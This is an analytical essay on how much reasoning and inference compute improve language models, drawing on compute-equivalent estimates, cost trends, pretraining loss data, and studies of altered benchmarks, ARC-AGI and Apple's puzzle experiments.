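However long the model reasons or however many answers it votes on, the response can't contain more information about the right answer than the model already had. A related bound covers accuracy. If m answers are equally likely, the chance of an error is at least

1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, which has 365 possible answers, the bound limits its accuracy to at most 12%. Blind guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the bound is loose, but it does not depend on the amount of reasoning. The argument applies to facts that can't be inferred from anything else, and many expert questions aren't about such facts.

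An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this account well. They gave GPT-5 mini questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

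The results by subject mostly follow the same division. An accounting question usually supplies the figures, so a model that knows the method can calculate the answer and check it. An LSAT argument contains everything needed to judge it. A question about a specific rule of Korean law usually doesn't state the rule, and a model that never learned it can only guess. Facts that a model has stored but can't easily retrieve fall in between, which is why some reasoning helps with recall but adding much more usually doesn't help.

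The game theory problems contain all the information needed to solve them, but thousands of extra tokens help little if the model never finds the pattern. In the fruit-counting task, Claude Opus 4 reached the right answer almost immediately, and further reasoning gave it more chances to abandon that answer.

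## Statistics over many models: the size and the cost of the gain

Turning reasoning on and off in one model shows how much it helps on a given exam. Statistics over many models can help estimate two things this comparison can't measure: how much larger a model would have to be to get the same improvement, and whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. They suggest that the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the uncertainty is very large. Reasoning also made each answer much more expensive, at least at first. In 2026, pretraining began to improve faster, which makes it harder to attribute recent gains to reasoning.

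### The compute-equivalent gain

Language models tend to score higher when developers pretrain them with more compute. Epoch AI used this relationship to express the gain from reasoning as a multiple of pretraining compute, called the compute-equivalent gain.

The researchers took the scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute. A simple curve of this kind is

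s(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

where s is the score, C is the compute, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. They then read off C*, the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by C₀, the compute that OpenAI actually used to pretrain the non-reasoning model:

compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀

By this estimate, GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model in the comparison, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The researchers think o1's reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute.

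The larger model is hypothetical, and there may not be enough text in the world to pretrain one that matches the biggest gains. The calculation also leaves out the extra compute that o1 uses on every answer.

### How much the slope matters

The result depends heavily on how steep the fitted curve is. If scores rise by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of Δ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(Δ/b). Epoch AI found that, across a wider set of models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase once compute passed 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, o1's 27-point lead over GPT-4o would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 180. For the same lead to be equivalent to a factor of 9, scores would have to rise by about 28 points per tenfold increase.

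This table shows the factor for three slopes. Its outer columns are for leads of 18 and 36 points, the ends of the 95% interval for o1's lead.

| Points gained per tenfold compute | 18-point lead | 27-point lead | 36-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 22 | 63 |
| 28 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

OpenAI's newer GPT models had better data and training methods as well as more compute. Their curve is probably steeper because it plots all of the improvement against compute alone. The other effects can be large. In the wider data, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released a year after the version of GPT-4 included, used less than twice GPT-4's estimated compute but scored 51% against 33%. At 12 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute would explain only about three of those 18 points.

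Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring such progress could make the compute-equivalent gain too small. The estimate of 9 is probably too low as a measure of how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 with its methods unchanged. It is more reasonable as a measure of how far ahead of OpenAI's usual path o1 was, but sampling error alone still leaves a range from about 4 to 19.

### Training or thinking time?

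Anthropic's Claude was the only other family with enough data. The researchers treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The gains for both families ranged from 1 (no benefit) to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. They varied a lot by test. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the contest, as on GPQA Diamond.

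Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode can be turned off, the researchers could also separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking. They measured the effect of training by comparing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 with thinking off, then divided the full gain by this effect to get the effect of thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

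But Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with thinking off, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a straight line through them. He then extended the line back to the length of Claude 3.5's answers to estimate what Claude 3.7 would have scored at that length. The difference between this estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score is the benefit of training alone.

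| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers on the MATH problems used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's. The estimate of how much of the gain comes from longer output is rough, because the line is based on a few settings of one model and Ord had to extend it beyond the data. He notes that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but when he used a curved one, he still attributed most of the gain to longer output.

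The larger problem is that training and length work together. Claude 3.5 would not necessarily have gained 28 points on MATH just by writing 30 times as much. When Epoch AI gave GPT-4o extra inference compute, it stayed well below o1-preview at the same number of tokens. Ord's percentages therefore show how much of the improvement a customer has to pay for with every answer, but not that reasoning training was unimportant, since the training taught the model to use the extra tokens.

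### Tests that showed no gain

Epoch AI also compared average scores for pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every test in its database that had suitable data. The gain from reasoning was essentially zero on about a tenth of the tests and more than five points on most of the others. Two of the smallest gains were on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing, a test of short fiction.

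A good story is harder to reward in training than a correct mathematical answer. Reading photos may depend more on a model's handling of images than on reasoning. Results on two other tests fit these explanations less well. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably pretrained with more compute.

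Tests usually have short, checkable answers, so a collection of them contains too many of the tasks on which reasoning models do best. The figure of a tenth therefore also can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary work that reasoning fails to improve.

### Has progress sped up?

If reasoning brought a one-off gain, scores should jump and then rise at the old rate. If it opened a faster route to improvement, they should also rise more steeply afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for both patterns in four measures:

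- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
- The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- A mathematics index combines contest problems with FrontierMath.
- An index based on WeirdML V2 measures how well models write machine-learning programs under tight limits.

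The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. They compared the curves by fitting each one to the early results, checking its predictions for the next six months, then adding another result and repeating. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past results closely.

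For the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The researchers used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a line twice as steep on that measure means the horizon doubles in half the time.

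WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. The researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed an acceleration.

The evidence for a faster trend is stronger than the evidence for its cause, partly because developers expanded reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and inference compute within the same few months. On each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so it is unclear whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results, and the researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

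The timing is also uncertain. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview. In comments on the forum LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist puts the change in mid-to-late 2024 and finds it only in OpenAI's models. OpenAI held the top scores for a while afterwards, so its speed-up looked like one for the whole industry. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

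nostalgebraist suspects that this later change was also the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic may have adopted later. That is plausible, but Anthropic had released a model with a thinking mode in February 2025. If reasoning caused both speed-ups, the amount of training must matter more than whether a model can reason at all.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

On OpenAI's launch chart for o1, AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grew 100-fold, or about 30 points per tenfold increase. If an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy, it costs ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The first 30 points add nine cents and the next 30 add 90 cents, but they look the same on the chart because its logarithmic compute axis gives every tenfold increase the same width.

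Ord made this point in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), and added that brute force can produce the same straight line. When researchers drew many answers from non-reasoning models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, the share of problems solved also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of answers. A straight line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning well.

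The axis also makes it easy to overlook a difference in budget. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, while o1's best score was 32%. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would charge about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test and published no results for the two models at the same cost. Better reasoning would appear on the chart as a steeper line, a higher plateau, or the same score at a lower cost.

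### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of two OpenAI charts for o1, one for inference compute and one for reinforcement learning compute. On the reinforcement learning chart, 100 times more compute raised AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is about half as steep as the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. On this reasoning, 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

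The exact number is less certain than the general pattern. The rounded endpoints imply that reinforcement learning would have to grow about 4,300-fold to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. A later chart of o1's and o3's training, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range, implies growth of about 7,400-fold.

Ord found two other comparisons that fit the pattern. o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on a set of software problems. The GPT-5 comparison adds little support, though, because it fits Ord's rule on the assumption that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed the amount.

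Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile early on, even at these rates, because it used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger.

Ord also estimated what it would take to match the 100-fold increases in pretraining that separated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to earlier research, such an increase is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold steps. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many steps, a million-fold increase that nobody could afford. In November 2025, he concluded that one or two more cheap improvements might be possible, and that most later gains from this approach would have to come from longer and more expensive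 answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from training and longer outputs come together. But it advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord estimated his slopes from few points and better training methods can change them. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common older method. That study used far less compute than o1's training, so its result may not hold at that scale. But if OpenAI made a similar improvement, reinforcement learning would scale about as well as inference compute does in Ord's comparison.

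### Falling prices

The same reply argues that the high cost per answer doesn't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this trend across many models. They worked out what each model cost to run on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price. They then fitted

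log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is log(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. If it is −2, for example, the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, every year.

For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond or the Mock AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and late 2025. The factor was almost half as large when the calculation included all models. The estimate for software problems was similar, but so uncertain that the price might not have fallen. Some of the decline came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, which many companies can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. They attributed the remaining decline, a factor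 of about 3 per year, to better algorithms.

Prices fell fastest for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. But the cost of running a test on a typical new model stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger or reasoned for longer. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore save nothing, even though matching last year's scores becomes much cheaper every year.

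If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold per year, a 1,000-fold cost disadvantage like o3's on ARC-AGI would disappear in three to just over four years. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may slow, and that small, cheap models often do better on tests than in practice.

The price data count against Ord's claim that the burden will persist, but they don't show that he was wrong about where the first gains came from. The FrontierMath example suggests that the split changes over time. A newer model reached the old score with about an eighth of the tokens, so an ability that once needed a very long chain of reasoning may later need a much shorter one.

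### Larger tasks or more effort?

A rising cost per task can also mean that models are attempting larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost per task rises tenfold, but the model is still 20 times cheaper than the person. If the successor instead does the one-hour task better but for $50, most of the cost advantage is gone. Only the second kind of increase eventually makes AI too expensive to use.

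Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for that view. A reader of the post suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of a task is doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

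The distinction matters a lot for METR's time horizon, where newer models do complete longer tasks. It helps much less with the exams in Ord's first analysis. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 answered the same GPQA Diamond questions, so the additional tokens there were extra effort on tasks of the same size.

### Better pretraining in 2026

Ord's forecast assumed that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing much improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI published data that allow a direct check. Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that testers look up the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over N tokens:

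L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

At a loss of 0.91, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of 40%, and at a loss of 0.76, 47%. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. It can therefore help distinguish better pretraining from better reasoning.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' losses with their scores on a capabilities index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, although they had about the same loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists more figures.

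| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, so better pretraining is an unlikely explanation for its lead. GPT-4.5, a larger non-reasoning model with a clearly lower loss, gained only ten points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. These comparisons are better evidence for reasoning than the trend lines are, because they hold one measure of pretraining almost constant. They also support Epoch AI's decision to pair o1 with GPT-4o when it calculated the compute-equivalent gain.

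Since early 2026, pretraining has contributed more. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's pretraining losses for METR. The losses fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

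OpenAI links its mathematical breakthroughs to this improvement. It reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing them, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In the original post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows that harnessing it better can produce large gains. But better pretraining also contributed to the 2026 proofs, so they are weaker evidence for the value of reasoning than the 2024 gains.

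OpenAI measured the loss figures on a small set of its own code, and a model can get better at predicting code without learning more chemistry or law. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the sudden change is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could distort comparisons between the two.

The fast rate may not last either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the seven-fold acceleration is partly catching up. But even a one-off improvement in pretraining would raise scores, and researchers who label every new model "reasoning" would attribute the whole increase to reasoning.

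## Altered and unfamiliar questions

A model's exam score can rise because the model reasons better, because its training data contained the questions, or because its developer trained it heavily on one format. Altered questions help separate these causes. New wording, irrelevant detail and unfamiliar formats should shrink gains that came from seeing the questions in training or from narrow practice, but not gains from general reasoning. Reasoning models have mostly kept their lead when testers changed the questions. They have done worse on puzzles that require hundreds of exact steps without tools, and on some visual questions that people find easy.

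### Sentences with the meaning swapped

In the sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed," anyone can tell which animal meowed without working out the grammar, because cats meow and dogs don't. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar, but here the waiter delivers the mail. A model that relies on familiar associations will probably answer "the mailman" when asked who delivered it.

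Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences of this kind, half of them plausible and half implausible, each with one to six nested clauses. Easy questions were about who did what, medium ones about the structure, and hard ones about chains of cause and effect. This table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in percent on sentences with six nested clauses, first with thinking off, then on.

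| Questions | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 → 94.6 | 43.0 → 91.9 |
| Medium | 55.7 → 84.1 | 57.4 → 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 → 58.8 | 15.6 → 60.8 |

The easy questions give the best evidence of general reasoning. With thinking off, Claude scored 38 points lower on the implausible sentences than on the plausible ones. With thinking on, the gap was less than three points, so thinking removed nearly all of its dependence on familiar associations. Thinking did not have this effect on every model. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models more on the plausible sentences.

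Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 18.0% to 58.8%, but these questions were difficult for reasons besides nesting. With thinking off, Claude got only 44.5% of the plausible hard questions right even when there was just one nested clause. Some of the accepted answers follow a convention that the model has to guess. For example, one question asks what resulted from the dog's involvement in "The dog that the mailman startled barked," and the accepted answer is "none". Thinking may have helped partly by making Claude better at guessing the convention.

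Thinking also lowered Claude's accuracy on medium questions about the simplest implausible sentences, from 95.0% to 82.5%. When asked to count the people or things in one sentence, it reached the right answer, four, but then began giving reasons for three.

### Reworded and newer questions

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested rewording on a larger scale, giving 21 models several versions of 902 school-level problems from GSM8K. The median model answered 93.8% of the original questions correctly, but got only 77.8% right in every wording. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because each extra version is another chance to make a mistake. The original wording was not systematically easier than the alternatives, although it should have been if the models had memorised it.

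Another check is to use questions written after a model's training data ended. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study by Apple researchers, compared results on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam but models did worse, which suggests that some models had seen the 2024 questions in training. However, with equal token budgets, thinking models led their non-thinking counterparts by more on the 2025 exam. If memorised answers had produced that lead, it should have narrowed. Each exam has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence that contamination was not the main source of the gain.

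*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that weaker models lost more accuracy than stronger ones on puzzles published after their training data ended. The two best models lost 24 to 35 points on illustrated puzzles when the testers removed the pictures, so they were not simply recalling those solutions from the text.

Faulty answer keys also provide evidence about memorisation. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical exam questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. A model that had memorised the key would have given the official answers anyway. This suggests the models hadn't memorised the answers to those 65 questions, though they may have memorised others.

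Bigger changes tend to cost more, as with the irrelevant passages in economics problems and the fresh olympiad problems that required full proofs.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

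o1-preview did only modestly well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by the organisation that runs the test, reports that it solved 18% of a set of unpublished puzzles, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o. It took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while the other two took 0.3. An outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the example grids. ARC Prize suggested that o1 did well where it could reuse patterns of reasoning from its training, and struggled where it had to invent new ones.

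Three months later, o3 reached 88%, at a very high cost per puzzle. The second version, in March 2025, kept the grids but was designed to resist brute-force search, which ARC Prize estimated could solve at least half of the original puzzles. It also had more puzzles that combine several rules. Reasoning models at the time scored in the low single digits on it.

The third version, in early 2026, replaced the grids with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. The score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports that, at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%.

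This table shows scores in percent from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
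| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Much of GPT-6's gain over GPT-5.6 on the third version probably comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. Even 62.7% would be a large improvement on GPT-5.6's 7.8%.

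The setup also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.0% at low effort, which left almost no room for improvement with more effort.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. At maximum effort, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize based that comparison on about 500 members of the public. The model's best run cost roughly $19,000, while each person was paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

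Models may have improved on each new version after a delay because their general reasoning got better, or because developers trained on similar puzzles once they knew the format. Inkling 2 Small solved most of the second version's grids and almost none of the third version's games, which suggests that skill at the grids does not automatically transfer to the games. But the games were new to everyone in early 2026, and within about six months a model played unpublished ones more efficiently than most people. Memorised answers can't explain that, though practice on similar games might have helped. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

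### Apple's puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player can move only one disk at a time and cannot place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

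The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on this and three other puzzles. They found three ranges of difficulty:

- On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well or better and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the thinking models were clearly ahead.
- On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. The results on medium and large puzzles resemble Claude's results on programming contests.

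### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. It argued that the study had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token budget fits a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. However, most models collapsed at around eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had for output.

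Later evidence partly supports this. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on the same puzzle, with up to 12 disks. In 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of R1's, the model gave up and wrote that the task was too long for it. Apple had studied these two reasoning models most closely. The share was 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose failures were mostly wrong solutions. Further training on successful solutions without such statements reduced the problem by more than half, so it is not a fixed limit.

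Early stopping doesn't explain the illegal moves. With eight disks, the models Apple tested typically made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks.

The accumulation of small errors is a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though it is equally reliable on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a model of accumulating errors fitted the results well, even when the disks were randomly relabelled to rule out a memorised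 solution.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the random choice of tokens in R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. Random token choice therefore isn't the only cause of the mistakes, though a model can still make occasional calculation errors without it.

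### Unsolvable puzzles and the use of code

In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He was right, and Apple removed those cases from its revised paper. The error doesn't overturn the result, because most of the models Apple tested had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

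When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easier because one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

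The dispute over tools is harder to settle with these puzzles. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are common in training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right about this example, because the same short program works for any number of disks.

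In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ran a better test with randomly generated problems. Each problem hides a long logical formula. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and must cancel out the effect of the known terms to find the next one. Random guessing has a 1 in 220 chance of success. The table shows correct answers at high reasoning effort.

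| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The models could not have memorised these formulas, but they could write a program that found the next term. With code, GPT-5.6 Sol had six misses at 255 terms, four of which were server failures. Without tools, the models became less accurate when they had to do a long calculation in text. Running the code evidently mattered more than having written it, because in a follow-up with smaller models, accuracy fell to about chance when Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in view but did not let the models run it.

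Apple's broad conclusion, that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving abilities, is therefore too strong. Its narrower finding, that they are unreliable at long, exact calculations without tools, still applied to leading models in mid-2026. However, the point at which they fail varies by model. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles on which every other model tested failed.

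### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Testers have also looked for questions that people find easy but models still get wrong. In an example from Epoch AI, someone wants to get their car cleaned at a nearby car wash, and some models suggest walking there. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday and trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's website now has a line through its claim that people outperform every model.

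*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Google released the test in November 2026. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

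Much of that drop comes from the stricter rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if no variant is harder than the original. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every result. The designers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

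Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on questions with pictures than on text questions, probably because a model that has misread a picture can't recover the missing detail by writing more about it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much wider gap on a harder visual test. Its tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, usually require looking at the picture several times. Three people averaged 96.1%. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Even maximum reasoning did not make up for these models' weak vision, though GPT-6 and its successors, which came out later, may do better.

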